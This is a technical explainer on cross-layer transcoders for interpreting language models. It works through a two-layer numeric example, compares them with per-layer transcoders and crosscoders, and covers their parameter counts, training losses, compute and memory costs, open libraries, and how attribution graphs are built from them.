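A nonzero decoder vector for layer 2 would mean that the layer 2 MLP tends to write something on tokens where the feature is active, but not necessarily because of the feature's concept. Training fits the decoder vectors to recorded activations, and the MLP may be responding to something else that usually occurs on the same tokens.

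### A two-layer example

An example model has two layers, no attention, and a residual stream with two entries. On one token, the input to the first MLP is $x^1 = (2, 1)$ and its true output is $y^1 = (1, 0)$. The CLT has two features in layer 1, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with encoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and a threshold of 1.5 each. Their pre-activations are 2 and 1, so only $f_1$ is active, with an activation of 2.

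Feature $f_1$ has the decoder vector $(0.5, 0)$ for layer 1 and $(0, 1)$ for layer 2. Its contribution to layer 1 is

$$\hat{y}^1 = 2\,(0.5,\, 0) = (1,\, 0),$$

which equals the true output. Its contribution to layer 2 is $2\,(0, 1) = (0, 2)$.

With no attention, the input to the second MLP is $x^2 = x^1 + y^1 = (3, 1)$. The CLT has one feature in layer 2, $g$, with the encoder vector $(1, -1)$, a threshold of 1 and the decoder vector $(0.5, 0)$. Its pre-activation is $3 - 1 = 2$, so it is active and contributes $(1, 0)$. The prediction for layer 2 is therefore

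$$\hat{y}^2 = \underbrace{(0,\,2)}_{\text{from } f_1} + \underbrace{(1,\,0)}_{\text{from } g} = (1,\,2).$$

If the true output is $y^2 = (1, 2.5)$, the squared error is $0^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.25$.

The example computes $x^2$ from the true output $y^1$, not from the prediction. In training, too, every encoder reads the original model's activations. Zhuo and colleagues run the model on text and record every MLP's input and output on each token they sample, which gives 72 vectors per token for a 36-layer model. The CLT predicts the 36 outputs from the 36 inputs. The recorded input to layer 20 already contains the true outputs of the 19 MLPs before it, so a bad prediction for layer 3 does not affect what the encoder at layer 20 reads.

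If the decoder vector of $f_1$ for layer 1 were $(0.4, 0)$ instead, the prediction for layer 1 would be $(0.8, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.04. In training, $g$ would still read $(3, 1)$ and have an activation of 2. But if the predictions replaced the MLP outputs in a running model, $g$ would read $(2.8, 1)$ and its activation would fall to 1.8. The prediction for layer 2 would change from $(1, 2)$ to $(0.9, 2)$. Ameisen and colleagues note that a CLT used this way reads inputs unlike those in its training.

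Since the prediction is a sum, it is easy to split by source layer. Write $c^{\ell'\to\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$ for the contribution of layer $\ell'$. Chatzoudis and colleagues measure its share of the prediction as

$$\frac{c^{\ell'\to\ell}\cdot\hat{y}^{\ell}}{\|\hat{y}^{\ell}\|^2},$$

averaged over tokens and inputs. In the example, $\|\hat{y}^2\|^2 = 5$, so layer 1 has a share of $4/5$ in the prediction for layer 2, and layer 2 itself has $1/5$. The shares always add up to 1, but some can be negative, when one layer's contribution partly cancels the others. They are shares of the prediction, so they leave out whatever the CLT fails to predict, here the missing 0.5.

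*Chessformer* (2026) describes a CLT trained on only two layers of a real model, the fourth and fifth layers of a chess-playing transformer. It has an encoder for each layer and decoders within and between the layers. The researchers used only these two layers because they had limited computing power and because, in preliminary tests, these layers tended to have the most interpretable representations.

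### Per-layer transcoders as a special case

If every decoder below the diagonal is zero, the sum for layer $\ell$ has only one term left:

$$W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell} = 0 \ \text{ for all } \ell' < \ell \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell}\,a^{\ell}.$$

A set of per-layer transcoders, one for each layer, is a CLT whose features write only to their own layer. The best possible CLT with the same number of features per layer can therefore reconstruct the MLP outputs at least as well as any such set. However, training may not find that CLT, and any improvement may not be worth the extra parameters.

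Zeroing these decoders in a trained CLT does not produce good per-layer transcoders, because the remaining decoders learned to supply only the part of each MLP output that the zeroed decoders did not. In the two-layer example, removing the decoder vector from $f_1$ to layer 2 changes the prediction for that layer to $(1, 0)$ and raises the squared error from 0.25 to 6.25.

A per-layer transcoder for layer 2 could replace the lost contribution with an additional feature $h$, which has encoder vector $(1, 0)$, threshold 1.5 and decoder vector $(0, \tfrac{2}{3})$. On the example token, its activation is 3 and it contributes $(0, 2)$, the same as $f_1$ did before. If only $f_1$ affects the first entry in layer 1, then $h$ is active on the same tokens as $f_1$ and always makes the same contribution. The per-layer transcoders need three active features on this token, while the CLT needs two. Two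 of the three have the same encoder vector and respond to the same thing in neighbouring layers.

However, the real MLP in layer 2 reads only $x^2$, as $h$ does. The CLT uses fewer features because it attributes part of that MLP's output directly to layer 1. As with any merged feature, this is accurate only if the two MLPs together perform a single computation.

### How crosscoders differ

A CLT's features can write to several layers, and so can a crosscoder's. The basic crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues reads the residual stream $h^{\ell}$ at all layers and computes a single set of activations from them:

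$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,h^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat{h}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

A crosscoder feature isn't tied to a particular layer, and information in layer 20 can influence the prediction for layer 3. Lindsey and colleagues call this version acausal. They also tried a weakly causal version, in which each feature reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. It has the same triangular decoders as a CLT, but it predicts the residual stream rather than the MLP outputs.

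Suppose the MLP in layer 1 writes $v$ to the residual stream. A weakly causal crosscoder feature that reads the stream after this write needs the decoder vector $v$ for layer 1 and every later layer, because $v$ remains in the stream and the crosscoder has to reconstruct it at each layer. A CLT feature needs $v$ only for layer 1. A CLT feature's decoder vectors therefore show which MLP outputs the feature helps to predict, rather than where the concept is present, as a crosscoder's do.

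| Dictionary | What one feature reads | What the dictionary predicts | Layers one feature writes to | Matrices for $L$ layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation at one layer | The same activation | One | $L$ encoders, $L$ decoders |
| Per-layer transcoder | The MLP input at one layer | The output of the same MLP | One | $L$ encoders, $L$ decoders |
| Crosscoder | Activations at all layers | The same activations | All $L$ | $L$ encoders, $L$ decoders |
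| Weakly causal crosscoder | An activation at one layer | Activations at all layers covered | Its own and all later ones | $L$ encoders, $L(L+1)/2$ decoders |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The MLP input at one layer | The MLP outputs at all layers | Its own and all later ones | $L$ encoders, $L(L+1)/2$ decoders |

In the table, the sparse autoencoder and the per-layer transcoder have a separate dictionary for each layer, and the crosscoders cover every layer, though crosscoders can cover fewer. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained weakly causal crosscoders on four layers of each model. They trained CLTs on all layers, but only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

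### Why a cross-layer transcoder is not an autoencoder

People confuse CLTs with autoencoders partly because of how researchers label them. McDougall and colleagues list CLTs among "multi-layer autoencoder models", although they define an autoencoder as a model trained to return its own input. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe CLTs as specialized crosscoders, and Lindsey and colleagues treat both SAEs and transcoders as special cases of crosscoders. Zhuo and colleagues explain more exactly that SAEs, transcoders and CLTs all have an encoder and a decoder with sparse features between them, and differ only in their inputs and outputs.

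A CLT is not an autoencoder, because its targets differ from its inputs. It reads $x^1, \dots, x^L$ and predicts $y^1, \dots, y^L$, whereas an SAE's target is its own input. In the two-layer example, copying the input $x^1 = (2, 1)$ would give an SAE an error of zero, but as a prediction of $y^1 = (1, 0)$, the same copy has a squared error of $1 + 1 = 2$.

The zeros above the diagonal also prevent features from copying their targets. Each layer's input contains the outputs of earlier layers. In the example, $x^2 = x^1 + y^1$. If layer 2 features could write to layer 1, they could read $y^1$ out of $x^2$ and copy it back as the "prediction" for layer 1, and part of the CLT would then be an autoencoder. With the zeros, every feature that contributes to $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ reads a vector that the model computes before $y^{\ell}$, so it can only predict $y^{\ell}$ from what comes before. This is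 why Lindsey and colleagues call CLTs strictly causal.

An individual CLT feature can still do something close to copying if the MLP itself does. Suppose an MLP reads a direction $u$ in the residual stream and writes $0.3u$, which strengthens the existing signal. A feature that detects $u$ and writes it again would then accurately describe what the MLP does.

Some evidence suggests that MLPs pass along existing features in this way. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that read the input to one MLP and reconstructed both that input and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups: those found only in the input, only in the output, and in both. The shared features' input and output directions tended to be only somewhat similar, and the similarity varied a lot. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that MLPs seem to relay many features without nonlinear changes, but in new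 directions.

One way to separate relaying from other computation is to give the CLT a direct linear connection from each MLP's input to its output:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{skip}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

McDougall and colleagues trained their CLTs with and without such a connection, using the same target in both cases. The connection has a bias and runs only from a layer's MLP input to the same MLP's output, so only the sparse features connect different layers.

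### How many parameters the triangle needs

An encoder or decoder matrix contains $m \times n$ numbers, where $m$ is the number of features per layer and $n$ is the width of the residual stream. There is one encoder per layer, but layer 1 needs $L$ decoders, layer 2 needs $L - 1$, and so on down to one for the last layer. That makes $L(L+1)/2$ decoders. Leaving out biases and thresholds, the total is

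$$N = mn\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right) = \frac{mn}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L),$$

which is also the formula that Barez and colleagues give.

The next table applies it to three openly available CLTs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the sizes of the CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Zhuo and colleagues trained the one for Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Model | Layers | Width | Features per layer | Encoder weights | Decoder weights |
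|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 1.07 billion | 9.13 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.98 billion | 13.25 billion |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 4.83 billion | 89.39 billion |

The Gemma CLT has 26 encoders and 351 decoders, each with about 37.7 million weights. In total it has 14.2 billion weights, more than five times as many as Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma CLT has fewer features and slightly fewer encoder weights than the Llama CLT, but about 45% more decoder weights, mainly because Gemma has ten more layers. The Qwen CLT has about 94 billion weights, while the model it was trained on has roughly 8 billion.

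Per-layer transcoders with the same features would have the same encoders but only one decoder per layer. For Gemma, a CLT therefore has 13.5 times as many decoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders, which fits Ameisen and colleagues' rule of thumb that the ratio is about half the number of layers. Features in earlier layers have more decoder weights. A feature in layer 1 has 26 decoder vectors with 59,904 numbers in all, while a feature in layer 26 has one vector with 2,304.

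Crosscoders avoid this quadratic growth if all their features share the same set of layers. According to *fmxcoders* (2026), which proposes a more compact crosscoder, a standard crosscoder has as many parameters as a set of SAEs with one for each layer. But it has only $m$ features for all $L$ layers, while a CLT has $m$ features for each layer.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that much of the triangle may be unnecessary. Instead of giving each feature its own decoder vector for every later layer, a CLT could learn one linear map between each pair of layers and apply it to all features. For example, with an $n \times n$ matrix $T^{\ell'\to\ell}$ for each pair, the decoders would be

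$$W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell} = T^{\ell'\to\ell}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell'} \quad\text{for } \ell > \ell'.$$

For the Gemma CLT, this would mean 26 ordinary decoders and 325 of these smaller matrices, or about 2.7 billion weights instead of 13.25 billion. However, two features that write in the same direction at their own layer would also write in the same direction at every later layer. A feature could no longer write only to its own layer while others in that layer also wrote to later ones, unless the shared map happened to send its direction to zero. Ameisen and colleagues suggested that shared maps might still capture most of the benefit of CLTs.

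## Training: the loss, the sparsity penalty and the cost

A CLT has to predict the MLP outputs accurately while keeping few features active. Ameisen and colleagues train theirs to minimize a loss with one term for each aim:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\bigr\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tanh\bigl(c\,\|w_i^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\bigr)}_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

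Here $w_i^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ joined end to end, as in the Cross-Layer TopK score. The researcher chooses the constants $\lambda$ and $c$ before training.

The first term sums the squared errors of all layers. A layer 1 feature therefore receives a gradient from every MLP output it helps predict, and layer 2 features learn to predict only what the layer 1 features leave out. So all layers of a CLT have to be trained together, whereas per-layer transcoders can be trained one at a time.

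In the two-layer example with $c = 1$, feature $f_1$ has an activation of 2 and the decoder vectors $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Concatenated, they have length $\sqrt{0.25 + 1} \approx 1.12$, so $f_1$ adds $\tanh(2.24) \approx 0.98$ to the sparsity sum. Feature $g$ also has an activation of 2, but its only decoder vector has length 0.5, so it adds $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. The inactive feature $f_2$ adds nothing. The squared error is 0.25, so the loss on this token is $0.25 + 1.74\lambda$.

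Removing $g$ would raise the squared error to 1.25 and lower the sparsity penalty by $0.76\lambda$, so $g$ reduces the loss on this token as long as $\lambda$ is below about 1.3. Removing $f_1$ would raise the error to 7.25 and lower the penalty by $0.98\lambda$, so $f_1$ reduces the loss as long as $\lambda$ is below about 7.2. As $\lambda$ rises, training first removes the features that contribute least to the reconstruction.

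### Why the penalty includes decoder length

As with L1, training could lower a penalty on the activations alone without making them sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. Ameisen and colleagues therefore penalize the product of activation and decoder length, which this rescaling doesn't change.

Conerly and colleagues treat the product of a feature's activation and the length of its decoder vector as the feature's real activation. After training an SAE, they rescale every feature so that its decoder vector has length 1, and scale its encoder to compensate.

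A feature has several decoder vectors, so their length can be measured in more than one way. The crosscoder penalty of Lindsey and colleagues adds the lengths layer by layer, which for $f_1$ would give 1.5 instead of 1.12. The gap widens with the number of layers. For four decoder vectors of length 1, the summed length is 4 and the joined length is 2. The joined length therefore penalizes a feature less for writing to many layers, which can favour features that bypass intermediate steps. Jakob Hansen tried the summed lengths while training CLTs for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. He saw little difference in how L0 varied between layers, but decoder lengths spread out more and $c$ became harder to set.

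### What the tanh does

When $u$ is small, $\tanh(u)$ is close to $u$, so the penalty on a weakly active feature is nearly proportional to its activation, as with L1. As $u$ grows, $\tanh(u)$ approaches 1, so the penalty on a strongly active feature stays near $\lambda$ even if its activation increases further.

The flat part removes most of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Take again a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1, a target of 3, and $\lambda = c = 1$. With an L1 penalty, training settles on an activation of 2.5. With tanh, it settles where

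$$2(3 - a) = 1 - \tanh^2(a), \qquad \text{which gives } a \approx 2.995.$$

A feature with a target of only 0.5 goes to zero under either penalty.

So $\lambda$ sets the maximum penalty for an active feature, and $c$ determines how strong a feature must be before its penalty gets close to that maximum. The table shows the value of the tanh for four features.

| Activation × decoder length | c = 0.25 | c = 1 | c = 4 |
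|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 1 (feature $g$) | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 2.24 (feature $f_1$) | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A large $c$ brings the penalty close to a count of active features but leaves little gradient for changing them. At the strength of $g$, the slope of the penalty is $0.42\lambda$ with $c = 1$ and about $0.005\lambda$ with $c = 4$. With a small $c$, the penalty behaves like L1 over a wider range, and shrinkage returns. Conerly and colleagues use $c = 4$ for SAEs, with $\lambda$ between about 10 and 20.

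Before CLTs existed, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the tanh penalty for SAEs in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*. According to a later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, replacing L1 with tanh improved the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error.

Google DeepMind trained its CLTs with the quadratic L0 penalty that Zhuo and colleagues later used in their JumpReLU comparison. In the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), McDougall and colleagues combine it with a second penalty on features that are active too often. In their residual-stream SAEs, a strong version of this second penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

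All these losses compare each layer's prediction with recorded activations, so they don't measure what happens when the predictions feed into later layers. Early attempts to address this by training on the model's final output did not work well. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues took GPT-2 per-layer transcoders with linear skip connections and trained them further, adding a loss for the difference between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of a model that runs on the transcoders' predictions. The difference, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried to optimize the replacement score itself and got unstable, noisy results.

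### Preparing the activations

OpenMOSS, the group behind another open training library, points out in its documentation that activation sizes differ widely between layers and that squared error grows with the square of activation size. If one MLP's outputs are ten times as large as another's, the same relative error counts a hundred times as much in the loss. A CLT trained on the raw vectors would use most of its features for the layers with the largest outputs.

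McDougall and colleagues therefore divide each layer's activations by a constant for that layer, so that their mean squared length is 1. After training, they build the constants into the weights so that the dictionary can read the model's unscaled activations. Anthropic's recipe for SAEs also uses a fixed constant but scales them to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width of the residual stream. This makes the squared error about $n$ times as large, so values of $\lambda$ from the two recipes are not comparable.

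Neighbouring tokens in a text tend to be about the same things, so most researchers shuffle them to make each training batch more varied. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later found that leaving out shuffling hardly affected the final CLT, though training was less stable. They suggest that large batches may make shuffling less important.

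A full shuffle requires storing all the activations first. For Llama 3.2 1B, each token has an input and an output vector of 2,048 entries in each of 16 layers. That makes 65,536 numbers, or 131 kilobytes at two bytes each. A billion tokens therefore take up about 131 terabytes, which matches the figure of more than 130 given by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. They recommend that researchers without that much storage keep a rolling buffer of a million or more tokens, shuffle within it, and refill it as training uses it up.

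### Starting dense and becoming sparse

Ameisen and colleagues draw the initial decoder weights at random from the range $\pm 1/\sqrt{Ln}$. A layer 1 feature has $L$ decoder vectors and starts with a joined length of about 0.58, regardless of the model's size. Features in later layers have fewer decoder vectors, so they start with shorter joined lengths.

Most recipes start training with far more active features than the trained model should have. Conerly and colleagues set the encoder biases of their SAEs so that roughly 10,000 features are active on each input, and raise $\lambda$ linearly from zero to its final value over the whole run. They think the dense start is important for avoiding dead features, since a feature that is never active learns little. Draye and colleagues follow this advice for CLTs. In their GPT-2 run, L0 fell by a factor of about a thousand as $\lambda$ rose. Explained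 variance peaked early and then declined, and the number of dead features grew.

McDougall and colleagues start from dictionaries already trained on single layers. Combining these directly produced many duplicates, because different layers had learned the same concepts. They now go through the layers in order, and for each feature they select, they exclude the features in later layers whose encoder vectors best match its decoder vector. They train the combined dictionary with a high L0 target at first, then lower it to its final value over 50,000 steps.

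To revive features that still die, Draye and colleagues add a third term to the loss, based on Anthropic's:

$$\lambda_{\text{dead}} \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\theta_i^{\ell} - z_i^{\ell}\bigr)\,\|w_i^{\ell}\| .$$

This term is zero for an active feature and otherwise grows with the distance between the pre-activation $z$ and the threshold $\theta$. In the two-layer example, $f_2$ has a pre-activation of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it falls 0.5 short. The gradient raises its pre-activation and lowers its threshold. The coefficient has to be tiny because almost all features are inactive on any given token. Conerly and colleagues use $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues caution that this term can make a CLT look better than it is by keeping useless features alive.

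The sparsity of the finished CLT is partly a matter of taste. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for a few hundred active features per token (L0) across all layers, because this gave interpretable results. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to raise the sparsity penalty for larger CLTs because L0 otherwise grew with the number of features.

### How much computation a run takes

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computation needed to train two CLTs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a processor performs, and convert the totals to hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, assuming it runs at half its maximum speed.

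| Model | Features, all layers | Training tokens | FLOP | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

A common rule of thumb puts training at 6 FLOP per weight per token: 2 for computing the output and 4 for the gradients. With $M$ features over all layers, a CLT has about $\tfrac{1}{2}Mn(L+3)$ weights. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, so

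$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}304 \times 29 \approx 6.7 \times 10^{10} \text{ weights},$$

$$6 \times 6.7 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{9} \approx 4.0 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP},$$

about 5% above the published estimate. The same number of features in per-layer transcoders would need only about a seventh as much, though Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs need fewer features and do at least as well for the same cost. Running Gemma itself to collect the activations adds little more than 1%.

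The 9B run takes 18 times as much compute as the 2B run. It trains 2.5 times as many features on 3 times as many tokens, and the 9B model is about 1.6 times as wide. With 42 layers, the 9B model also needs more decoder vectors per feature, which increases the compute by another factor of 1.6.

Real runs can take much longer than such estimates suggest. Draye and colleagues trained their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on 307 million tokens in 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s (about 141 GPU hours, at about 4,850 tokens per second). By the formula, the CLT has about 20 billion weights, and training it should have taken 21 hours on one H100 at half speed. The estimate covers only arithmetic, but the GPUs also have to load activations and exchange results.

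CLTs for small models take little compute to train. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire describes training a CLT with 589,824 features for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens. By the same formula, that would take a little over an hour on one H100.

### Memory and traffic between GPUs

A CLT of this size does not fit on one GPU. The 67 billion weights of the Gemma 2 2B example take up 134 gigabytes at two bytes each, and their gradients take up the same amount. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also stores two running averages for every weight. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that these averages generally need four bytes each to keep training stable, which adds another 535 gigabytes. The total of about 800 gigabytes would fill ten H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting any activations.

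Researchers therefore split the CLT across many GPUs, which is called sharding. Ameisen and colleagues give each GPU a share of the features. Every GPU receives the same activations and computes what its features contribute to each layer's prediction. The GPUs then sum their contributions, in a step called an all-reduce, so that each has the complete prediction and can compute gradients for its own features.

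The all-reduce makes the network between GPUs a bottleneck. A GPU whose memory is full of weights does about the same amount of arithmetic per token whether the weights belong to a CLT or to a single-layer transcoder. But the CLT's GPUs have to add up a vector per token for every layer, instead of just one. For Gemma 2 2B, with a batch of 32,768 tokens and two bytes per number, that means 3.9 gigabytes of predictions per training step instead of 0.15.

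Dividing the decoders by output entry instead of by feature avoids sending these predictions. Each GPU holds some of the entries of every decoder vector, say the first hundred, and computes the prediction and its error for only those entries. The GPUs then only need to send one another the active features and their strengths, which takes a few hundred numbers per token instead of 59,904. Ameisen and colleagues proposed this but had not built it. EleutherAI's *clt-training* library does it, and in a test on four GPUs it used 47.8% of their theoretical computing speed, compared with 40% when the decoders were divided by feature.

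The division works only with sparse kernels, which are GPU routines that skip inactive features. Decoders make up 93% of the weights in the Gemma example, so these kernels could avoid a lot of computation. McDougall and colleagues report that with sparse kernels, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. Zhuo and colleagues got much of their 2.9-fold speedup from the same two changes.

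Skipping inactive features does not always save time. An ordinary matrix multiplication fetches each decoder vector once and reuses it for many tokens, whereas a sparse kernel generally has to fetch it again for every token that uses it. Draye and colleagues found that their sparse method was faster below about 20 active features when each layer had 8 times as many features as the residual stream has entries, and below about 100 when it had 32 times as many.

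### What is openly available

Anthropic has not released its training code, but several open libraries can now train cross-layer transcoders. EleutherAI's *clt-training*, which focuses on TopK, computes activations as it needs them. This saves storage but prevents shuffling. *CLT-Forge*, which Draye and colleagues published in March 2026, covers the whole process from training to displaying results. It can store activations on disk at one byte per number and compress them further. Draye and colleagues report that this reduced storage for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to around 4, but they also report 3.6-fold compression, which would leave more than 5. Reading stored activations is faster than computing them again, so storing them is worthwhile when a researcher uses the same activations for several runs.

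Many researchers will prefer to download a trained CLT. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) maintain *circuit-tracer*, a library for tracing circuits with transcoders. In May 2026 the CLTs it supported included one for Llama 3.2 1B with 524,000 features, two for Gemma 2 2B with 426,000 and 2.5 million features, and one for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Researchers can browse the features of the larger Gemma CLT, about 98,000 in each layer, on Neuronpedia. Hansen's CLTs for Qwen 3 also work with *circuit-tracer*.

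Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. Its CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models have 256,000 or 512,000 features and a target L0 of 50 or 150, and each has a second version for the instruction-tuned model. In August 2026, the *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT* model card still listed no CLTs for the larger models, so researchers studying those models have to use per-layer transcoders and crosscoders instead.

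## From a trained transcoder to a graph of feature interactions

To explain how a model produced a particular word, a researcher puts a trained CLT's predictions back into the model and calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

### Running the model on reconstructions

Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by swapping every MLP output in the original network for the CLT's reconstruction. The attention blocks stay and compute their patterns as usual. With a tilde for values in the replacement model, layer $\ell$ computes

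$$\tilde{x}^{\ell} = \tilde{h}^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(\tilde{h}^{\ell-1}), \qquad \tilde{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\tilde{x}^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \tilde{h}^{\ell} = \tilde{x}^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\tilde{a}^{\ell'}.$$

An error in one layer's reconstruction changes the input to every later encoder, so later feature activations are slightly wrong and add new errors. Attention carries the errors to other tokens, and the attention patterns also change because the heads compute them from the altered residual stream.

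Thresholds can turn a small error into a larger one. Suppose a new token in the two-layer example has the input $x^1 = (1.6, 1.3)$ and a true first MLP output of $(0.8, 0)$. Feature $f_1$ has an activation of 1.6 and reconstructs this output exactly. Feature $g$ then reads $(2.4, 1.3)$, so its pre-activation is 1.1, just above its threshold of 1, and it contributes $(0.55, 0)$ to the second layer. If the decoder vector of $f_1$ were $(0.4, 0)$ instead of $(0.5, 0)$, the first reconstruction would be $(0.64, 0)$. The pre-activation of $g$ would fall to 0.94, and $g$ would contribute nothing. An error of 0.16 in layer 1 would change the prediction for layer 2 by 0.55.

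The replacement model built with Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of their test prompts. It can't explain the original's answer on the other half, because it gives a different one.

### Matching the model on a single prompt

The local replacement model removes the mismatch for one chosen prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors by which normalization divides, and all MLP inputs and outputs. For every layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, they then calculate what the CLT gets wrong,

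$$\varepsilon_c^{\ell} = y_c^{\ell} - \hat{y}_c^{\ell},$$

and add this vector to the reconstruction as a constant. In the original two-layer example, where $x^1 = (2, 1)$, the errors are $\varepsilon^1 = (0, 0)$ and $\varepsilon^2 = (0, 0.5)$.

The outputs now match exactly. The first encoder reads the same input as before, so the reconstruction plus the stored error equals the true MLP output. The second layer therefore also receives the correct input, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

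The recorded attention patterns and normalization factors also stay fixed, so attention is linear and normalization divides by a constant. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that determines whether a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as one very large, fully connected network that spans all the tokens of the prompt, with features as its neurons.

An exact match of outputs does not show that the two models work the same way, because even an untrained CLT would match. If none of its features were active, the stored errors would equal the MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

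The two-layer example shows how this can happen. Suppose the real second MLP computes the second entry of its output, 2.5, by multiplying the first entry of its input, 3, by 5/6. If a researcher sets the first MLP's output to zero in both models, the real second MLP reads $(2, 1)$, and the second entry of its output falls to about 1.67. In the local replacement model, $f_1$ still writes 2 to that entry and the stored error still adds 0.5, so the entry stays at 2.5. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the two models agree after such changes.

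### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model on the one prompt that model was built for. It has a node for each token embedding, each active feature at each position, and each error vector. It also has nodes for possible output tokens. The values of these output nodes are logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities.

An edge runs from a source $s$ to a target $t$ and gives the direct effect of one on the other. For two features, it is

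$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \Bigl(P_{(\ell,\,c_s)\to(\ell_t,\,c_t)}\; w_s^{\ell_s\to\ell}\Bigr)\cdot e_t .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $w_s^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $P$ describes how the decoder vector changes between the source's position and the target's. For two features on the same token with no attention in between, $P$ is the identity, and the edge is a plain dot product.

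In general, $P$ is a sum over all routes between the two positions. At each layer, a vector either stays where it is or passes through an attention head. The head multiplies the vector by its attention weight and by its OV matrix, a fixed matrix that determines what the head writes for a given input. If a head attends to the source token with weight 0.6, it writes 0.6 times its OV matrix times the decoder vector.

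The sum over $\ell$ covers every layer that the source writes to before the target reads the stream. For example, a head in layer 7 can take what a layer 5 feature writes in layers 5 and 6 and carry it to a later token. If the target is in layer 9, what the feature writes in layer 8 can reach that later token only through layer 9's attention. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives almost the same formula but includes the target's layer in the sum. The extra term should make no difference, because a feature reads the stream before its layer's MLP writes to the stream.

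In the two-layer example, $g$ has the encoder vector $(1, -1)$ and a pre-activation of 2. The input contributes $(2, 1)\cdot(1, -1) = 1$, and $f_1$ contributes

$$2\,\bigl[(0.5,\,0)\cdot(1,\,-1)\bigr] = 1.$$

Together they make up the pre-activation of 2. The other decoder vector of $f_1$, $(0, 1)$, does not contribute because it writes to layer 2, after $g$ has read the stream.

The same method works for an output token's logit. Suppose the logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with $(1, 1)$. The final stream is $x^2 + y^2 = (3, 1) + (1, 2.5) = (4, 3.5)$, so the logit is 7.5. The next table splits both values by source.

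| Source | Contribution to $g$ | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 3 |
| $f_1$ | 1 | 3 |
| $g$ | – | 1 |
| Error in layer 2 | – | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 7.5 |

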